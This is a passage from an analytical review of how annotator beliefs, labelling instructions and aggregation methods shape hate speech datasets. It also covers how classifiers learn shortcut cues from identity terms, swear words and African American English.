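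Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ clearly in their ratings of posts in African American English.

In a second study, Sap and colleagues imitated an ordinary labelling project, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. People with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more racist, with a coefficient of 0.21, which rose to 0.47 for posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. However, the AAE posts could also contain swear words, so some of the effect may come from vocabulary that people dislike in any dialect.

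Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The researchers take this as a sign that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity as prejudiced annotators do. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and a correlation shows only that two sets of scores rank posts similarly, not that either set is too low.

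Annotators' stereotypes about the group a post mentions can also affect its label. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace this influence from annotators to labels to classifiers. They first asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. They used ratings of intelligence to measure perceived competence, and ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness to measure perceived warmth. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, all chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

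For each extra point of competence that annotators attributed to a group on an eight-point scale, they marked 3% more of the posts about that group as hate speech. This adds up to about 23% between the bottom and the top of the scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other annotators also fell by about 25% per point. How warm they thought the group was made no clear difference.

The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained annotators labelled 27,665 posts, with at least three judging each post. Davani and colleagues could not question these annotators, so they estimated stereotypes by measuring how closely each group's name is associated with words for competence in Wikipedia articles. Annotators again disagreed less about groups with high competence scores. But posts that mention these groups were less likely to be labelled as hate, the opposite of the first result. The researchers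 suggest that the trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, were more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attack those groups more often.

Three kinds of classifier, each trained on 100 random splits of the corpus, all produced more false positives on posts about groups with low competence scores. For BERT, false positives fell by 20% for each one-unit rise in the score. The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent.

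The link from annotators' stereotypes to the classifiers' errors is the weakest part of this argument. If Gab users mostly attack groups with low scores, a classifier would learn the names of those groups as cues even if every label were correct, just as the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets learned words about sport. The third study also measures errors against the annotators' majority label, so it cannot detect cases where that label was itself wrong. The first study is stronger evidence, but only of a modest effect on individual annotators.

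### What the annotators are told

Sap and colleagues asked people for their own reactions. Many dataset makers instead give annotators a definition, which should leave less room for personal beliefs. How much less depends on how detailed the instructions are.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their own opinions, as in a survey, and treat disagreement as part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they ask people to apply written rules whether or not they agree with them, so disagreement means that somebody has misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets do neither properly, so their labels neither record a range of opinions nor follow one standard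 consistently.

They illustrated the difference with 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every tweet as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
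| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects agreement for chance. It is low in the first group despite 74% agreement because most answers were the same, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 67% of the time.

The short definition did not raise agreement. The annotators who received it also tended to disagree about the same tweets as those who gave personal opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Labels collected with a definition of a sentence or two may therefore reflect personal reactions much as labels collected without one do. The experiment is small, and its tweets come from a collection built by searching for hate terms. A rule about slurs can determine the labels for many such tweets, so detailed guidelines might improve agreement less on implicit abuse.

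High agreement can also be misleading when abuse is rare. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues note that the platform that supplied Davidson and colleagues' annotators reported 92% agreement. Yet a majority of annotators chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and all of them chose it for only 1.3%. About three-quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech therefore had at least one dissenter.

Even complete agreement does not show that the labels are right. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs, which shows only that they share a preference. Similarly, the kappa of 0.78 shows that Röttger and colleagues' guidelines made people apply the same rule, but it does not show whether the rule was good.

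A written rule can introduce an artefact. Annotators who follow Waseem and Hovy's criterion about slurs will mark quoted lyrics and reclaimed slurs as hateful, and a classifier will learn that a slur alone makes a text hateful. If the label is supposed to identify hatred towards a group, training annotators to apply the rule more consistently would make this problem worse.

Detailed rules also leave gaps, which annotators have to fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues mention the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. An earlier experiment by Sap and others on labelling AAE showed that targeted instructions do not fully remove prejudice either.

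### How majority voting changes the labels

Using the majority's label reduces the errors caused by carelessness. Suppose each annotator makes a mistake 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if all three make a mistake (0.2³ = 0.8%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%), so 10.4% of the labels are wrong. With five annotators, this falls to 5.8%.

Majority voting removes minority opinions as effectively as it removes accidental errors. If 20% of annotators consider a certain kind of post abusive and the rest do not, the minority's view decides 10.4% of those posts' labels with three annotators per post and 5.8% with five. The table extends the calculation, assuming that the team assigns annotators to posts at random.

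| Share of annotators who hold a view | Labels it decides with three votes | With five votes | With eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |

Collecting more votes per post improves the labels only if the majority is right. If 70% of annotators share a misjudgement, for example that a certain swear word is always an attack, 78% of the affected posts get the wrong label with three votes and 92% with eleven. The extra votes strengthen the artefact because they make the word a more reliable predictor of the label.

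Voting also makes labels inconsistent when opinion is more evenly divided, even if each annotator is consistent. If 40% of annotators find a phrase hateful, a majority of three will mark it as hateful in 35% of the posts that use it. Two such posts will get opposite labels 46% of the time (2 × 0.352 × 0.648), depending on which annotators saw them. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran identify this inconsistency as a reason why merging votes loses information.

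The rule for breaking ties also affects the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages. For several languages, some posts had four annotators, and the makers of the datasets labelled two-against-two ties as "hate". With only two possible labels, a post that 20% of annotators consider hateful would have an 18% chance of being labelled "hate", because two votes out of four would be enough.

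### Testing against individual opinions

Testing a classifier against individual annotators' labels is one way to keep the information that merging them loses. But individual labels contain mistakes as well as opinions, so Gordon, Zhou and colleagues developed a method called the disagreement deconvolution to separate the two.

"The Disagreement Deconvolution" defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. If a person gives a different label with probability *p* each time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose annotators who see a comment twice change their answer 18% of the time. Then *p* is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In practice, few annotators see a comment twice, so the paper pools repeated answers for comments with similar levels of disagreement. If a dataset has no repeated answers,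 it estimates *p* from how well patterns across annotators predict each person's votes.

The researchers next correct the votes for annotator error. With an error rate of 10%, if 30% of the votes on a comment are for "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 25%. If only 10% of the votes are for "toxic", the estimate is zero, and the researchers treat all the dissent as error. They then draw many primary labels for each comment in these proportions and score the classifier against all of them.

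The best classifiers reach a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the Jigsaw toxicity data, meaning that they rank a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one 95% of the time. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues calculated that even a perfect predictor of the majority's verdict would score only 0.73 against individual annotators' primary labels. That figure assumes yes-or-no answers, and a model that ranked comments by the share of people who consider them toxic could score higher. But a website has to make a yes-or-no decision about each comment, and many people will disagree with those decisions even if the classifier uses no shortcuts. User complaints are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the wrong cues.

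### Models that predict individual annotators

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran keep each annotator's labels separate during training. Their model uses BERT to turn a post into a list of 768 numbers, then passes the list to 18 output layers, each of which learns to predict the labels of one annotator of the Gab Hate Corpus. Only a minority of the annotators labelled each post, so the training loss for a post counts only their layers. All 18 layers share BERT, so BERT learns from every post. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 labels and takes the majority.

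The researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Both had to predict the majority's verdict.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Shared BERT, one output layer per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
| 18 entirely separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

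Using one shared model to predict each annotator's label before taking the vote improved F1 by about two points and took little extra computation. Training a separate model for each annotator did worse, probably because some had labelled too few posts. In a similar test on detecting six emotions, the shared model beat the model trained on voted labels on only two, and many of the 82 annotators had labelled very few examples.

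The ordinary and shared models disagreed on 1,945 Gab posts. In 58% of these cases, the ordinary model wrongly flagged a harmless post, and most of those posts contained a slur, the name of a social group or a similar cue. In another 22%, the shared model missed a hateful post that the ordinary model caught. The shared model may rely less on such cues as shortcuts, but the comparison does not establish this, because a stricter threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses.

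The model is more clearly useful for identifying posts that people are likely to disagree about. If its 18 predictions are evenly split, a website can send the post to a human moderator. The variance of the predictions, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right.

Researchers can also predict how a particular person will label a comment, without combining annotators' labels by vote. Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022) did this in *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?* for about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that 4,053 people had labelled for aggression. Their best model, which takes an annotator's identity code along with the comment, had a macro F1 of 81.9, compared with 72.6 for a model given only the comment. The comment-only model predicts the same label for everyone, so it must be wrong about somebody whenever annotators disagree. The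 gap therefore shows that individuals' judgements follow predictable patterns, but not that the personalised model recognises aggression better. The personalised model also requires earlier labels from the person whose judgement it predicts.

Belay and colleagues tested a compromise between one output layer for all annotators and one for each annotator. They calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed, grouped people who tended to agree, and trained an output layer for each group, usually three. On 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages, average macro F1 was 61.2 with majority labels and 73.9 with this method.

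Much of that gain comes from two datasets on which the majority-vote models failed. On the English dataset, again the Gab Hate Corpus, the majority-vote model scored 47.4, while calling every post harmless would score about 47.5. On the isiZulu dataset, it scored 21.0, while assigning either one of the two common labels to every post would score between 20 and 23. These models had apparently learned almost nothing, though Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran had trained a working majority-vote model on the same English posts. Without these two datasets, the averages are 66.1 and 72.5, a smaller but still considerable improvement.

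Little of this improvement is due to grouping. In seven of the 13 datasets, the total number of annotators was about the same as the number per post, so every annotator formed a separate group. In the other six, average macro F1 was 72.1 with an output for each group and 71.5 with an output for each annotator. The main practical advantage of grouping is that it needs fewer outputs when a dataset has many annotators.

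### Choosing whose opinion counts

Each of these models still needs a rule for turning many predictions into one decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs the classifier choose the rule. That person specifies the makeup of an imaginary jury, usually of twelve people, by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws many matching juries from the annotators in the dataset, predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

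Like a film recommendation system, the model combines information about the comment with what it has learned about each annotator and the groups they belong to. Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as they would have had in a random draw from the dataset's annotators, and the verdict changed for 14% of comments. The choice of annotators therefore affects a substantial share of decisions, though the changed decisions are not necessarily better.

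Models that preserve disagreement between annotators also preserve the annotators' prejudices. If an annotator with racist beliefs rates anti-Black posts as harmless, a model with an output for that person will learn to do the same. Disagreement deconvolution does not solve this, because it removes only answers that people would not usually repeat, and a prejudiced annotator may answer consistently. Grouping annotators could increase the influence of prejudice, because two annotators out of eleven would control a third of the final vote if they formed one of three groups.

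Defenders of these methods can reply that majority voting does not remove prejudice either. If most annotators share a prejudice, the label reflects it and voting discards objections from the others, who may belong to the group under attack. Fortuna and colleagues argue that researchers should instead state whose perspective a model represents and which groups it is meant to protect. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) adds that disagreement can come from the text and its context as well as from the annotator, and that trying to minimise it conceals these causes. If a model represents annotators' opinions separately, people can examine them and decide which should count.

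This reply assumes that the person in charge can recognise the prejudiced annotators and wants to exclude them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good intentions. The method also selects jurors by recorded characteristics, which are an imperfect guide to beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' studies, Black and white annotators gave similar ratings to AAE posts, so adding Black jurors might do little to correct misjudgements of AAE. Selecting by politics might do more, but few datasets record the attitudes that had the strongest effects.

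The alternative is prescriptive annotation, in which all annotators apply one written definition. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends it for content moderation, and Röttger and colleagues make the same case for companies that have to apply a published policy. Two users who post the same sentence should get the same result. Users can also read a written rule and argue against it, which is harder to do with the combined opinions of 18 annotators. However, somebody has to choose the rule, and Fortuna and colleagues call this a political decision because it determines which groups receive protection. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the decision can disregard minority views if the people affected have no part in it.

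A written definition also makes shortcuts easier to identify, because it specifies what the label is meant to measure. A model that flags every swear word is wrong if the rules exempt swearing that targets nobody, but it may be correct if the labels record annotators' personal reactions. Opinion surveys are still useful for finding out whom a rule would offend or fail to protect, but the case for a detailed definition is stronger when the labels will train a moderation classifier. The individual votes should also be kept so that others can check how annotators applied the definition.

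*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each post, as well as the label. Most projects don't keep this information. A researcher who finds that a word predicts the toxic label could use it to check whether annotators were applying a rule about slurs or reacting to the word without relying on a rule.

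## Identity words, swear words and dialect as cues for toxicity

Only some artefacts become shortcuts, and researchers have good evidence that three kinds of cue do. Trained classifiers give higher toxicity scores to posts that name certain social groups, contain swear words or slurs, or are written in African American English.

### Identity terms

Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from talk pages. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments.

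| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Implied share of its uses that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the ratio of the frequencies in the other two columns by 9.6%, the share of toxic comments in the held-out test set. By these figures, the training data contain about 270 acceptable comments with the word "gay" and about 370 toxic ones. The classifier, a neural network, therefore had few examples from which to learn when the word is harmless.

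This problem barely shows up on a held-out test set, so Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted each identity term into every template. Templates such as "I am <identity>" and "<identity> people are just like everyone else" were non-toxic, while those such as "I hate all <identity>" were toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between terms comes from the terms themselves.

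They then tried to correct the imbalance by adding passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, until the share of toxic texts among those containing each term matched the average for the dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. People did not label most of the 4,620 added passages. The researchers assumed that encyclopedia text is not toxic, and in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic. For comparison, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, and they trained every version ten times.

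| Measure | Original data | With random passages | With identity-term passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, held-out comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| ROC AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Unevenness of false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Unevenness of miss rates | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

Dixon and colleagues measured unevenness by adding up the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall error rate. The sums are too large for a single model, since there are only about 50 terms and no gap can exceed 1, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the correction and about 11 afterwards.

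The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from harmless uses of the terms and not from the extra text. This is unusually direct evidence that skewed counts cause the errors, but more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained, which suggests that they are not the only cause. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, yet it had one of the highest false positive rates. One likely reason is that neural networks represent words with similar uses in similar ways, so what a network learns about "gay" can carry over to "bisexual". Fewer than 40 training comments contained "bisexual", too few to do much to prevent this.

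Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm from such an error depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life on it. But if moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word "gay" will appear sooner than other comments.

Template sentences are short and artificial, which is one reason Borkan and colleagues later designed measures that compare groups on real comments. However, templates isolate the effect of the identity term, which real comments cannot do. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) used templates to test newer classifiers in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. They took 333 templates from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and made seven versions of each, one per group. They left out templates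 with slurs aimed at particular groups. From each sentence's score, they subtracted the median score of the seven versions, which left only the effect of naming one group instead of another.

All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The classifiers included a Perspective model that detects attacks on identity and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to screen the inputs and outputs of other language models. The largest shift was 33.9 points, for sentences about Black people, in ToxDect-roberta, a classifier whose makers had specifically tried to reduce bias. The larger Llama Guard model's scores shifted less than the smaller one's.

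Jin and colleagues assume that a sentence is equally hateful whichever group it names. This is reasonable for "I hate immigrants" but less so for a template that says a group belongs in a zoo, which repeats an old racist insult when the group is Black people. Some of the shift for Black people may be justified for this reason, but this would not explain the shift for gay people.

Identity cues cause missed hate speech as well as false alarms. On a second, more varied set of examples written by GPT-3.5, Perspective caught 97% of the hateful posts about Black people but only 62% of those about women and 55% of those about disabled people. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from the scores of posts about that group. Recall rose to 78% for women and 75% for disabled people, while precision fell by only two or three points, so low scores for posts about these groups were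 a substantial cause of the misses. The same correction did little for ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard, because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1.

### Swear words and slurs

A swear word is some evidence of abuse, so it becomes a shortcut only when a classifier relies on it so heavily that the rest of the post doesn't affect the prediction.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, measured how closely the labels in three Twitter datasets follow such words, using a list of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 other swear words. The third dataset, AbuseEval, comes from searches for less loaded phrases such as "you are" and "gun control", and experts decided which of its offensive tweets were abusive. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

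| Dataset | Tweets with a listed word | Abusive or offensive, with a listed word | Abusive or offensive, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Founta and colleagues | 32% | 83% | 8% |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% | 26% |

In Founta and colleagues' dataset, a program that flagged exactly the tweets containing a listed word would have a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%. A classifier that learned only this rule would score fairly well on a held-out test. In AbuseEval, the same program would catch only 32% of the abusive and offensive tweets.

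The 99% figure for Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' dataset is high because they collected their tweets by searching for Hatebase terms. Some of these terms have harmless everyday meanings, which created an artefact in the opposite direction. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that a simple classifier trained on this dataset treated "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" as evidence against hate speech.

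Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each dataset and examined its errors. BERT tended to classify anything without a listed word as normal, so it missed much of the implicit abuse. It also flagged harmless tweets that contained listed words, but this tendency was weaker. A moderator who checks only flagged posts would see the false alarms but not the misses, and could easily misjudge which error is more common.

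The model trained on Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' tweets was the least likely to raise false alarms on swearing, even though nearly all of those tweets contain a listed word. The dataset includes almost 4,000 acceptable tweets with such words, and its annotators were told not to judge by single words. Tweets collected by searching for offensive words can therefore teach a classifier about harmless uses, if annotators recognise them. However, the dataset contains only 49 abusive or offensive tweets without a listed word, far too few to teach a classifier about implicit abuse.

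The false alarms most affect communities that use rude words in a friendly way. Some groups have reclaimed slurs, which members use among themselves as neutral or affectionate terms. Others insult each other as a game. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on the tweets of prominent American drag queens. Many of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Dias Oliva and colleagues explain that drag queens use "mock impoliteness" to build solidarity and to prepare each other for hostility from outsiders.

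The comparison involves both false positives, such as a high score for a drag queen's harmless tweet greeting a friend as "bitch", and false negatives, such as a low score for a white nationalist's polite but hateful tweet about racial purity. But comparing whole accounts does not give a false positive rate, and some of the drag queens' tweets may have been hostile. The definition of toxicity is also a problem, because Perspective's label depends on whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion, and a stranger might well leave one that the participants were enjoying.

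Reclaimed slurs seem to be harder for classifiers than ordinary swearing. Sabadin and colleagues point to two results from the original HateCheck study, which tested four classifiers. Accuracy was between about 18% and 40% on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and almost perfect on harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had seen many examples of swearing for emphasis but few of slurs used in solidarity. This fits Yin and Zubiaga's finding that false alarms are rarer when the training data include many harmless uses, although neither study varied only the number of such examples.

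### African American English

Dialect is harder to study than single words because it involves vocabulary, spelling and grammar together. It also overlaps with swearing, since speakers of AAE use neutrally some words that other people consider rude. In an example from Sap, Card and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is not an insult to speakers of AAE, at 95%.

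Twitter does not record its users' race or dialect, so researchers have to infer them. Most use a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. The three collected about 60 million tweets with location data and looked up the racial makeup of each neighbourhood in the US census. From this, the model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It treats each tweet as a mixture of these four kinds of language and estimates the share of each. Researchers often count a tweet as African American English if the estimated share of language typical of Black neighbourhoods is above 80%.

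Sap, Card and colleagues applied this model to two of the main datasets. In Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' tweets, the estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and at −0.06 with "hate speech". In Founta and colleagues' tweets, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and at 0.14 with "hateful". Sap, Card and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its false positive rates on held-out tweets, calculating the rate for each label among the tweets without that label.

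| Training data | Label wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Some of the errors in the first row may be milder than they appear, because tweets without the label "offensive" include those labelled as hate speech. Overall accuracy on this dataset would have hidden the problem, since it was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). This was presumably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a network that classified nearly all of them as offensive usually matched the annotators' labels.

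Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. Three were by Waseem and Hovy; Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues; and Founta and colleagues. The fourth was one that Waseem had relabelled with the help of activists, and the fifth was a dataset about harassment by Golbeck and colleagues. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language was consistently typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods.

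Each value in the table is the rate at which a classifier gave a label to Black-aligned tweets divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets, so 1 means no difference. The last two columns each cover only tweets containing one word, either the reclaimed form of the n-word, which ends in "-a", or "bitch".

| Training data | Label | All tweets | With the n-word ("-a") | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
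| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets more often for every kind of abuse except racism, a label the first two classifiers rarely assigned.

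Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber conclude that the disparities tend to persist among tweets with the same keyword, though they are usually smaller. Some disparity in flagging did remain for three of the datasets, most clearly for sexism in tweets with the n-word. But the conclusion is too strong for the other two, those of Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and of Founta and colleagues. Classifiers trained on these gave one of their two abuse labels to about 99% or more of the tweets with either keyword, whichever group the tweets came from, so the groups differed only in which label their tweets received.

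The two keywords explain at most about a quarter of the original gap. The classifier trained on Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' dataset labelled 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%, so together they could account for at most about 3.5 points. The rest must come from other features of the tweets, which could be other swear words or harmless features of AAE. The researchers did not examine which words the classifiers relied on.

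Later classifiers show a similar gap. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave AAE text scores averaging 1.8 times those for standard American English. Developers can also use similar scores to select training text for language models, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that toxicity and quality filters disproportionately remove AAE.

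### How far the dialect estimates can be trusted

The dialect model measures language, not race. Many African Americans write in AAE only some of the time or not at all, and some people who write in it are not African American. The strict thresholds also select people who use the most distinctive vocabulary and leave out those who switch between dialects.

Sap, Card and colleagues checked the estimates against a survey of 4,132 Twitter users who had stated their race. The correlation between the model's AAE estimates and being African American was only 0.21. They also ran their classifiers on these users' tweets. On average, the classifier trained on Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' dataset gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive and tweets by white users 13.5%, a ratio of 1.5. When they compared tweets by estimated dialect instead, the ratio was 2.1. One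 would expect a smaller ratio for self-reported race if many African Americans do not tweet in AAE. Because the gap still appears when people report their own race, it is not simply a product of the dialect model.

A more serious concern is circularity, because the dialect model identifies AAE by its words, and annotators find some of those words offensive. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, acknowledge that this could exaggerate the association between AAE and abuse. Among tweets by Black users, the model would classify those full of swear words typical of Black neighbourhoods as AAE, but not those without distinctive words. The AAE group may therefore contain more swearing than AAE does in general.

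### Biased labels or different content

The dialect gap has two possible explanations. Annotators may have labelled harmless AAE posts as offensive, or the AAE posts in these datasets may contain more of what the labels are meant to measure. Comparing how often a classifier flags posts in each dialect cannot distinguish the two. Sap, Card and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

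The high false positive rates show that the classifier has learned a shortcut, but not whether the shortcut came from the labelling or from the choice of posts. These rates count errors only on posts that annotators labelled non-toxic, and a skewed choice of posts can cause such errors even if every label is correct.

There is good evidence that the choice of posts contributed. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected their dataset by searching Twitter for terms in the Hatebase lexicon. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber explain that AAE is over-represented in it because some Hatebase terms common in AAE appear on Twitter much more often than other terms in the lexicon.

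Davidson and Bhattacharya found that the association between AAE and abuse in Founta and colleagues' dataset is also explained mainly by swearing. They used a topic model to sort the words of 75,023 tweets into 30 topics, two of which were much more common in abusive tweets than in normal ones. One consisted of curse words typical of AAE and was strongly associated with the dialect. The other consisted of different curse words and references to pornography, and abusive tweets in AAE contained less of it. Most of the other topics had little connection with either AAE or abuse.

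More swearing does not necessarily mean more abuse, though. The tweets that best represented the AAE topic included a complaint about Mississippi and a warning not to fight over unfaithful partners. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubted that the people who wrote these tweets meant to abuse anyone. The AAE tweets do differ in content, but whether that content deserves the label depends on what the label means. Calling a tweet full of curse words "offensive" may be defensible, but calling it "hateful" is not.

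The hate speech labels are clearer evidence of a labelling problem. When Sap, Card and colleagues left out tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in Founta and colleagues' dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so most of the association depends on one reclaimed word. Yin and Zubiaga give an example of a tweet in that dataset that uses the word in a friendly way but is labelled "hateful". The correlation between AAE and "abusive" did not depend on any one word.

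Sap, Card and colleagues also tested annotators directly by collecting new labels for 1,351 tweets from three groups, with five annotators per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was told the likely race of its author. These are the results for the AAE tweets.

| Information given | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
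|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information reduced the share of tweets that annotators thought might offend someone, by 22% and 29% respectively. Only information about race had a statistically clear effect on whether the tweets offended the annotators themselves.

This is the best evidence that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it does not show how many of the original labels were wrong. The instructions told the second and third groups that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. One example for the third group was a tweet by a Black author that contained the n-word and was marked as not toxic. Annotators may have understood the dialect better or simply followed the new rule. About three-quarters of them were white, and some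 may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced. The published results do not include tweets in other dialects, so they cannot show whether the instructions made annotators more lenient in general.

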